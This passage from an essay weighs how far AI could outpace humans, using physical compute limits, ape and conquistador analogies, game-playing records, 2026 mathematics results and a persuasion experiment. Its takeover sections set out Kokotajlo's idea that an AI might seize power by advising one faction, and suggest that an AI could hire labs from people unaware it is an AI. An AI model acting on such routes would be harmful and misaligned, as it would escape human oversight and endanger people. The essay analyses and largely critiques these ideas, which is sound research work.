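The slowdown also has two possible causes. We may be running out of important things to discover, or only of those simple enough for people to discover. AI will slow down where we did if the first is true, but could go much further if the second is. Data on human scientists cannot separate these causes, because every scientist in the data had a human brain. An AI that made a major discovery in a field where people had stalled for decades would be better evidence than more citation data.

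### Limits from physics

Physics can set an upper bound on computing without historical evidence. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, could grow. It is a rough research note from Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill's project on AI feedback loops. The note measures growth in factors of ten and leaves out obstacles such as regulation.

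| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 (13 in an earlier version) |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 2 |
| Better chips near the limit for ordinary computing | about 6 in total |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | a further 9 |

The production figure is the easiest to check. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy use about 3,000-fold. Together these give a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light would provide roughly a billion times more energy still.

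The limit for chips depends on the energy each operation uses. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. Forethought assumes that a simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13, so they could improve by about six and a half orders of magnitude. Chips that avoided erasing information might be even more efficient, if anyone could build them.

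The software figure is much less certain. It starts with an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29, assuming the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would have needed 100,000 times as much computation to learn, which leaves at least five orders of magnitude to gain. Davidson and Houlden add another four to ten because learning could be more efficient than it is in the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, the material they learn from could be better, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. The total is nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of twelve.

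The guess about GPT-6 now looks too high. OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that only about ten models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest training systems planned for 2028, which would cost $140 billion each, could train models with about 5 × 10^28 operations. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* puts the low end of what chip supply might allow by 2030 at 10^29 operations.

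If GPT-6 used 10^27 operations instead, the same reasoning would give a software figure of about ten. That correction is small compared with the allowance of four to ten, which is mostly judgement. The comparison also assumes that the model is about as capable as a person. A model that needed 10^27 operations and still learned less than a person would leave more room for improvement, so the size of the training run alone cannot determine how much room there is.

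### Speed and energy

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person is also based on hardware. Their calculation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows a thousand transistor steps for each spike of a neuron. They allow that many because they reject a cruder model in which each neuron is either firing or silent and fixed wiring determines what happens next. Real spikes vary in strength, and fixed wiring could never learn. They would be surprised if computing whether a neuron should fire took many more than a thousand steps, because brains do most of their work in parallel.

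Signal speed gives an even larger ratio. *Plenty of Room Above Us* compares the brain's fibres, which carry signals at 75 metres a second, with a machine, whose signals can travel about four million times faster. A machine 600 kilometres across could send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain 15 centimetres across, so a physically large AI need not be slow.

Energy is a more practical constraint on speed. Forethought's figure of 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning equals about 10^15 a second over thirty years. A mind doing the same work 10,000 times faster would need 10^19 a second, which would take about a megawatt on today's chips, or about a third of a watt near Landauer's limit. These figures are rough, since nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, but they suggest that physics would allow an enormous number of very fast minds.

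### What more computing would buy

None of these numbers measures a gap in capability. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced about one generation of progress, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, the trillionfold improvement in software would amount to four more generations, and all 32 orders of magnitude would amount to fewer than eleven. Nobody knows whether later generations would bring as much improvement as earlier ones, or what an AI four generations ahead of a given model could do.

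The best-studied relationship between computing and performance is about prediction. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that scaling laws relate a model's accuracy at tasks such as completing a text to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a tenth of the avoidable error. Twelve such increases would leave 28% of it. We can't tell from the error figure alone whether that improvement would mean a slightly better guess at the next word or the ability to solve a problem the model previously failed.

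Extra computing power helps very little with some tasks, whether people use it to run more copies of an AI, run them faster or build a better model. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, making the starting errors a thousand times smaller extends the forecast by only about twenty days. A codebreaker who tries every possible key gains even less when the other side can respond. A trillion times more computing power would let the codebreaker search keys about 40 bits longer, but the other side could cancel that advantage by adding 40 bits to the key.

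## Humans and apes, conquerors and conquered

Computing power is a poor guide to what a better mind could achieve, so forecasters also look at cases where one group came to dominate another. Humans dominate chimpanzees, which have smaller brains. In the sixteenth century, Spaniards conquered the Aztecs and the Incas, whose brains were the same kind as their own. Comparing these cases may help show how much dominance depends on better brains and how much on tools, knowledge and allies.

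### A brain four times as large

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve on Earth but never seen intelligence. Early humans have just begun to talk. The Believer predicts that brains building on one another's work will one day design complex machines in centuries, roughly a thousand times faster than natural selection could. The Skeptic thinks this is absurd because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years, and their best product so far is a hand axe, which is crude next to a living cell. The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, so if early humans can trade ideas, chimpanzees should do it 95% as well.

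The Skeptic reasons sensibly from the record and turns out to be completely wrong. When a reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied that it was a surface analogy, and that if it proved anything, the debate would have ended. He explained that he had chosen it using knowledge it did not contain, and that its main purpose was to stop people from dismissing a possibility because it sounds absurd. The analogy does that well, but it doesn't show how likely another such change is.

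Another reader pointed out that a useful gene could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, so better brains could spread only as humans spread. Ideas, by contrast, pass between people by imitation, which limits how far ahead an inventor can get. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could install an AI's improved thinking method in a human head. That is true, but people might still be able to copy the AI or use what it produced.

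*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that human brains are about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and that our ancestors took around five million years to evolve the difference. Yudkowsky thinks most of the gain in ability came from better ways of processing information, since evolution could have enlarged an earlier ape's brain much sooner. On this view, a very large gain in power did not need a vast increase in hardware.

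Yudkowsky also argues that the returns to better thinking were not running out. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking were worth little, evolution would favor a smaller brain that used less energy, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough uses efficient bulbs to cut the electricity bill. But brains grew as they improved, so extra thinking must have been well worth the energy it used. He adds that if the returns had been falling steeply, other species should have nearly caught up. Millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the rest, whereas only one species has language and technology.

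The argument is reasonable for the range between chimpanzees and people, but the evidence doesn't extend beyond humans, where a forecast about AI would begin. Yudkowsky also admits that the argument yields almost nothing quantitative. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that recent selection for bigger brains has not been strong. The difficulty of childbirth might explain this, although he is not sure that human heads have reached the largest size that birth allows.

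### What evolution was selecting for

The best-known reply, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or passing on culture, so a few simple changes might have made them much better at those things. Similarly, a breeder who has always selected dogs for guarding might make quick progress when first selecting for herding. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even though the group gains enormously. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

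Christiano's reply is mainly about how suddenly a gap would open. He thinks that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world. When Yudkowsky and Christiano later discussed the essay in writing, they began with a passage that places their main disagreement in the period before superintelligence exists. An AI could still end up as far beyond unaided people as people are beyond chimpanzees. But if Christiano is right, people would have the second-best AI to help them, and the leading AI's advantage over its actual competitors would be much smaller.

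*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions whether evolution had really overlooked anything easy. Culture may be of little use to an animal until it can copy others accurately. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, and then passes it to one more learner, the skill lasts on average for

1 / (1 − *p*) learners

At 90% accuracy that is ten learners, at 95% twenty, and at 99% a hundred. A modest improvement in memory or attention could then greatly increase what a population accumulates. The post gives this explanation a 40% chance of being the most important, against 45% for Christiano's and 15% for the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for other animals to acquire. It describes these as very rough guesses.

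AI developers could overlook something too. The same post points out that the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them. Developers also leave most of a modern system's design to automatic training, which may produce abilities somewhat different from the ones they wanted. The post gives only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement.

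Human evolution also differs from AI development in how much earlier learning was being lost. Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it. Once humans could pass knowledge on, each generation could draw on what many earlier lives had learned. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that AI research has no similar store of lost learning to recover. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old computation would help relatively little. For example, if every model used ten times as much computation as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined would have used only about 11% as much as the newest.

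### Toddlers, apes and lost explorers

Christiano and his critics both treat the ability to accumulate culture as central to humans' advantage over apes. If it accounts for most of that advantage, a better brain alone may help less than the ape comparison suggests.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests included finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and using a tool. The social tests included following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching someone else.

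| Share of answers correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children had much larger brains than the chimpanzees but did no better on the physical tests. They were much better at learning from others, the skill that lets knowledge build up.

But the experiment compared toddlers with apes up to 21 years old, and nobody doubts that adult humans reason better than adult chimpanzees. The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that using human experimenters put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tests. The results are better evidence about which human skills develop first than about how much an adult's brain could achieve without culture.

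In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes adults who lacked the cultural knowledge they needed to survive. Two of them, Robert Burke and William Wills, ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people gave the explorers food made from the spore cases of a fern called nardoo. The explorers learned to gather and grind nardoo, but they did not learn the steps that make it safe as a staple food, and Burke and Wills died even though they had plenty of it to eat. John King, the only survivor of the party that had crossed the continent, lived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

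Henrich's case from northwest Greenland lasted decades, whereas starving explorers had only months to learn. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group. The survivors had normal human brains, knew that kayaks and bows and arrows were possible, and badly needed them, but no longer knew how to make them. They went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them.

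Henrich concludes that people owe most of their success to what their communities have learned over many generations. Yudkowsky takes this explanation seriously and compares dividing the credit to explaining the gain on an investment portfolio. If the whole portfolio gained 20%, then the more the shares earned, the less the bonds can have earned. Similarly, the more a larger population and writing contributed to the Moon landing, the less was due to better brains. If the main gain came from first becoming able to accumulate knowledge, an AI could not repeat it.

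He gives two answers. First, chimpanzees might never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly to one another, so accumulating knowledge requires a good enough brain. Second, humans may be only barely able to accumulate knowledge, because they have to talk and teach, whereas AIs could copy a skill directly. He then considers the objection that going from no accumulation to a little may matter much more than going from a little to a lot. He replies that people had been writing for thousands of years when the printing press arrived, yet the gains that followed seem to have been larger than those from writing or speech.

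The printing press is good evidence that sharing knowledge more efficiently can still bring benefits long after people first learned to share it. It did this without improving anyone's brain, so it supports the view that AIs would have a large advantage if they can copy what they learn, but it does not show how much advantage would come from each AI being cleverer than a person.

### Teams and their tools

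Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligence already exists in the form of people working together with software and large stores of knowledge. Naam's example was the chip maker Intel, which used its faster chips to run better design software, which helped it design still faster chips. This feedback loop did occur, but Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger.

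If Naam is right, an AI has to outdo whole companies and research communities with all their equipment, which is much harder than outdoing one person. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly compare AI with people who can use AI themselves. Vinding argues that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power stations would produce no more energy. He puts the efficiency of most machines and energy technology at 15% to 40% of the physical maximum, so even perfect engineers could not double it three times.

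This limit applies only to doing the same thing with less waste. Nobody could have made TNT thousands of times more powerful, but physicists found a different source of energy. Intel's engineers also kept thinking at human speed, so its record doesn't show what happens when the engineers improve along with the chips. Naam and Vinding make a stronger case about what an AI has to beat.

Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess game that gives some idea of how far numbers can make up for individual ability. Garry Kasparov played against the rest of the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated them. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, and Kasparov said he had never worked so hard on a game. He still won, after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky later noted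 that Kasparov had been reading the team's public discussions, which makes his victory considerably weaker evidence that individual ability can beat numbers.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquest is a different test from the comparison with apes, because both sides had similar brains and the measure of the gap is who won. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three cases. It relies mostly on encyclopedia articles, and Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian.

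| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Dates given | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European force | About 500 at landing | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Technical advantage | Steel armour, horses, guns | Steel armour, horses, guns | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannons |
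| Opponents' troubles | Resentful subjects; later, smallpox | Civil war and plague | Local conflicts |

Kokotajlo thinks technology was necessary but not sufficient for conquest. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better. He attributes the difference to the invaders' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had acquired by practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa.

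Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, with few resources, only moderately better technology and skill, little initial knowledge and serious internal quarrels. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo infers that an AI might take power without anything like godlike technology, perhaps by advising one group of people in its struggle with the rest. In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and had not changed his overall opinion.

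### Allies, disease and steel

By Kokotajlo's own figures, the army that took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was larger than "a small force" suggests. By May 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army or less. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may well have been about the same size. The Spanish contingent had also grown, partly because Cortés took over an army that had come to arrest him and was twice the size of his own.

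The historian Matthew Restall makes the local allies central to the story in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). He attributes the Spanish victories mainly to epidemic disease, division among the native peoples and steel weapons, and rejects the idea that a handful of exceptional men were responsible. Tlaxcala, the city-state that supplied much of Cortés's army, was an old enemy of the Aztecs with its own reasons for fighting. Restall also shows that finding interpreters, recruiting allies and seizing a ruler were routine Spanish methods, developed in the Caribbean before Cortés used them. This fits Kokotajlo's point about experience quite well, although recruiting local allies in this way works only where the opponents are divided.

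The sources tend to exaggerate Spanish control. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquistadors' accounts present an exploitative project as a just war and belittle the native population. Kokotajlo repeats the traditional story that Cortés held the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled the city through him. In a later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), Restall argues that the long captivity was largely invented.

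The role of disease is harder to settle. In comments on his study, Kokotajlo argued that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had made much progress, that it killed his allies too, and that he still had to fight a huge army for Tenochtitlan. He also noted that plague played no part in Afonso's success. These are good points, but an epidemic can decide a war without killing most of the defenders. Smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor within months of his taking office. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived.

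Divisions among the defenders helped smaller foreign forces elsewhere too. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, after the commander of a large part of the Bengali army secretly agreed to change sides. Clive's advantage in diplomacy seems to have mattered more than his soldiers' weapons.

### Expeditions that failed

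Yudkowsky and Soares claim that small advantages have repeatedly led to dominance, and they give the conquistadors as their example. But their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't list groups that had similar advantages and failed to dominate anyone.

The example is also a doubtful case of a small advantage. The peoples of Mexico and Peru had no iron tools and no animals to ride, while people in Europe and Asia had been working iron for more than two thousand years. That is a large technological lead when measured in years. Afonso's opponents, who had gunpowder and sometimes more cannons than he did, are a much better example of facing a small advantage.

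Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had chosen his cases for their outcomes. He replied that three great conquerors from one small region in one generation could hardly be a coincidence, that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other Indian Ocean where the Portuguese might have failed. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing, and looked for a third case because he expected one to exist. That counts slightly in his favour, but because he was looking for a successful conqueror, his search would not have turned up failed ones.

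Many expeditions also failed. Afonso failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513, so the Portuguese never fully closed that trade route to their rivals. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese off the coast near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, three times as many as Pizarro had. He had the same kinds of weapons and had seen firsthand how Pizarro won. Within four years, he and almost half his army were dead, and the survivors left without conquering anything.

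The Mapuche of southern Chile held out much longer. In 1553 they killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, under the leadership of Lautaro, who had once looked after Valdivia's horses. They learned to fight cavalry with massed pikes and then became skilled riders themselves. In 1598 they killed another governor, and within a few years the Spanish had abandoned all their towns south of the Biobío River. Most of the region stayed independent until the late nineteenth century.

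Technology alone cannot explain why the Spanish won so quickly in Mexico and Peru but failed in Chile, because they had much the same technology in all three. The Mapuche in Chile had no emperor to seize and no capital whose fall would end the war, and they had time to learn from the Spanish. The general claim that small advantages repeatedly gave dominance should therefore be narrowed: they sometimes did so where the other side was centralised, divided or ill, and could not adapt in time.

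A related objection is that the Europeans' advantage came largely from what they brought with them. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander who had failed to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528, marched inland with about 300 men and lost contact with his ships. His men ate their horses and melted down stirrups, spurs and crossbows to make nails for boats. Only four of them are known to have reached Spanish territory, eight years later, and some of the four had spent years as slaves of local people.

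These men still knew everything they had learned in Europe, but had no foundry, shipyard or gunpowder mill in which to use it. They were also few, hungry and ill, and a larger group with years to spare might have rebuilt some of their tools. Yudkowsky similarly finds it plausible that even a superintelligence would need a while to build advanced tools if it started in the thirteenth century without any knowledge of physics or chemistry. He thinks such a delay is much less likely today, when laboratories can already make proteins and vast amounts of data are available.

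### Beginning with everything people have written

An AI trained on everything people have written would start with much of what separates us from our ancestors of 100,000 years ago. If humans surpassed apes mainly by accumulating knowledge, the AI would begin roughly level with us and could not repeat the ape-to-human jump the same way. It could still get well ahead of any one person, since nobody can read more than a tiny part of what has been written, and it could get ahead of large groups if its copies could share what they learned.

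If better brains contributed a great deal to humans' lead over apes, a mind better than ours might get much more out of the same books than we have, just as a person can learn a lot from books that are useless to a chimpanzee. The ape comparison makes this believable, but we can't use it to estimate how much more, because it includes only one improvement in brains, and culture changed along with it.

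Henrich's account of Burke and Wills also shows why written knowledge may not be enough. The explorers could read, but nobody had written down how to prepare nardoo. Much of what engineers, nurses and farmers know from practice is still unwritten, and an AI would have to learn it from them or by trial and error.

When Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire, he could know what had happened in the Spanish conquest of Mexico, while the Inca emperor Atahualpa apparently did not. An AI that learned from human writing would not start with that advantage, because people can read the same histories. Its lead would have to come from what it worked out for itself, or from using human writing better than its opponents did.

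An advanced AI would also need access to tools and people. Cortés needed local labourers to help build and carry the 13 boats he used to besiege Tenochtitlan. An AI might be able to hire a laboratory or a factory over the internet, but only if somebody were willing to work for it or did not realise that the customer was an AI.

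## Fields where machines have already passed people

Analogies with apes and conquistadors are indirect ways to estimate how far AI could outpace people. In some fields, machines have already competed with people, so researchers can measure the gap directly. The oldest cases are games, which have fixed rules and produce a result within hours. More recent cases come from mathematics, protein science and persuasion.

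### The rating gap in chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

*D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point. A player rated 200 above an opponent should score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner's rating at about 800 and the highest human rating ever recorded at 2882. Enthusiasts' rating lists put the best chess programs at around 3600. That lead of about 720 points is about a third of the distance from the beginner to the top human. Against such a program, the top human could expect 1.6 points from a hundred games, or roughly three draws and no wins.

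Chess engines get these ratings by playing one another and hardly ever play people in serious games, so engine and human ratings may no longer be comparable. The gap between engines and people may also be close to its maximum. The best engines draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of engine tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could not be rated much higher than these engines.

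### Go and the edge of the truth

Around New Year 2017, a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, known as Master, played 60 fast online games against leading professionals and won them all. Among the players it beat was Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. He wrote afterwards that people had spent thousands of years refining their tactics, and computers had now shown that they were completely wrong. He doubted that any human had touched even the edge of the truth of Go.

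Later in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go from the rules alone, beat Master by 89 games to 11, so the program that had shocked him had not reached the limit of skill at the game.

Handicap games suggest a smaller gap than his words do. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, each worth roughly a free move. Professionals used to guess that they would need about three stones against a perfect player. In January 2018, Ke Jie took two stones against Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, and lost. Two stones is a large gap between professionals, but it is within what they had guessed, and it is small compared with the thirty or so ranks, each worth about one stone, between a beginner and a strong amateur.

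A machine that is much stronger than people on average can also have serious weaknesses that a person can exploit. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It found a way of encircling groups of stones that KataGo badly misjudged, though no professional would have fallen for it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games with it in early 2023.

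### Giving up a piece

In a chess odds game, the stronger player starts with less material. Both sides otherwise have the same kinds of pieces, so odds games isolate skill in a way that Pizarro's victories cannot.

In 2007 the engine Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in every game and won their match 5½–2½. In 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, 2½–1½ over four games, giving him a different advantage each time, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. More recently, a version of the engine Leela adapted for odds play has beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth one point, a knight is worth three of each army's 39 points. Superhuman skill can therefore make up for the loss of about a thirteenth of the army, at least when the human has little time to think.

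Leela needed adapting because an ordinary engine chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply well. When it is a knight down, it rates every position as lost and has little basis for choosing the ones that people find confusing. The adapted version looks for positions in which people go wrong. Its skill can make up for missing pieces only as long as the opponent makes mistakes, and a careful opponent can make fewer by exchanging pieces until the position is simple. In a slow game, a grandmaster with an extra queen would almost certainly beat any engine.

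### Games with no room at the top

Perfect play leaves no gap in noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 possible positions.

Draughts, or checkers, has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many for anyone to memorise. The American champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in about forty years. He beat the program Chinook in 1992, and in 1994 they drew six games before illness forced him to withdraw. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues, who built Chinook, proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Tinsley must have been close to perfect already, which shows that even a task far too complicated to work through by hand can leave machines almost no room to outperform the best person.

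### From beginner to champion

In Grace's data, chess programs took about as long as computers had existed to go from beating the worst players to beating the best. Some forecasters have argued that AI would pass through the human range almost at once, because a dull person and a genius differ far less from each other than either does from a mouse. The blogger Scott Alexander found this convincing until he saw the data, as he recounts in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*.

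The figures below come from the chess study, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Korzekwa's (2020) page on the video game StarCraft, and AI Impacts' (2020) summary of its work on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

| Task | Time to cross the human range | From superhuman to the best program of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years | about 11 years |
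| Go | over 30 years | 3 years |
| StarCraft | about 21 years | – |
| ImageNet | 3 years, from untrained to trained people | – |

The StarCraft date is debatable because a program can give commands faster than any person, and because AI Impacts elsewhere describes the level reached as "high professional". The ImageNet figure covers a narrower range of people than the others. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project to collect more such times, found that researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed an average person.

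These times depended on how fast computers improved and how much people spent on the problem, so they are a poor guide to how long AI would take today. But chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the level of a human champion, which suggests that this level is not a natural stopping point for machines.

Human champions also improved. AI Impacts notes in its chess study that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without engines, because top players learn from them. Professional Go players also began to make better and more original moves after strong programs became available. Machines therefore lead players who can study them by a little less than they lead players who have never seen them, but people have not caught up in either game.

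### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. The best system solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A nearly perfect score can't show how far a system's ability might extend beyond the test.

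Open problems have no such ceiling. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and they became an informal yardstick for AI. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to make that yardstick rigorous. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom picked 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

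The same system solved nearly all the problems that mathematicians had already solved and very few that they had not. But mathematicians had solved none of the second set when Bloom chose it, so solving two of those problems for at most $300 each is an impressive lead on that task, even if nobody knows how hard people had tried. Because the set leaves out everything that mathematicians have proved, it is better evidence of what AI can add to their work than of whether AI is the better mathematician.

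By late October 2026, 17 of the 68 hard problems on a list published within the previous two months had solutions, according to Epoch AI (2026), which counts solutions found by people as well as by AI. Some of that speed may come from the attention the list attracted.

OpenAI's own announcements are harder to judge. In August 2026 it published ten results by Astra with proofs that Lean had checked. Lean's check removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). None of the ten had been peer reviewed. Caution is reasonable because in October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had mostly found solutions already in the literature. OpenAI also tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's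 *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that it has not disclosed how many, so Astra's success rate is unknown.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts written by a model it has not made public. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many include Lean proofs and that OpenAI warns the others could contain errors. The number mostly measures how much the model can write until mathematicians have read the manuscripts.

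At least some of AI's achievements in mathematics are well established. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) states that AI had made significant contributions to research mathematics on its own by July 2026. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in a plane. Epoch adds that results vary greatly in significance, so it asks mathematicians to rank its open problems.

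### Proteins and the limits of the yardstick

AlphaFold's lead is over laboratory work, because people were never very good at predicting a protein's shape by reasoning alone. In a contest held every two years, teams predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and receive a score out of 100 for how closely their predicted positions match the measured ones. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4. The organisers regard about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement, so higher scores partly reflect errors in the measurements. A machine could become much more accurate than this without its score showing it.

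### Persuasion against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of persuasion in 18,978 online conversations. Persuasion seems like a task on which a machine might have little advantage, because people differ in what moves them and no rulebook defines a good argument. Volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

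| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. In a second round, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could easily have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two rounds did better than the AI.

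The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion, and the accuracy of those claims mattered less. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when limited.

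This is one of the few experiments to separate the speed of thinking from its quality, and speed seems to account for nearly all of the AI's advantage. The AI was about as good as a champion debater who could write five times as much without pausing.

Speed was also enough to affect behaviour. In another round, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

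The effects faded, however. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the volunteers again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, and neither side had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a friend or a trusted doctor might do better than the AI or the human persuaders did.

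### Is there little room above trained people?

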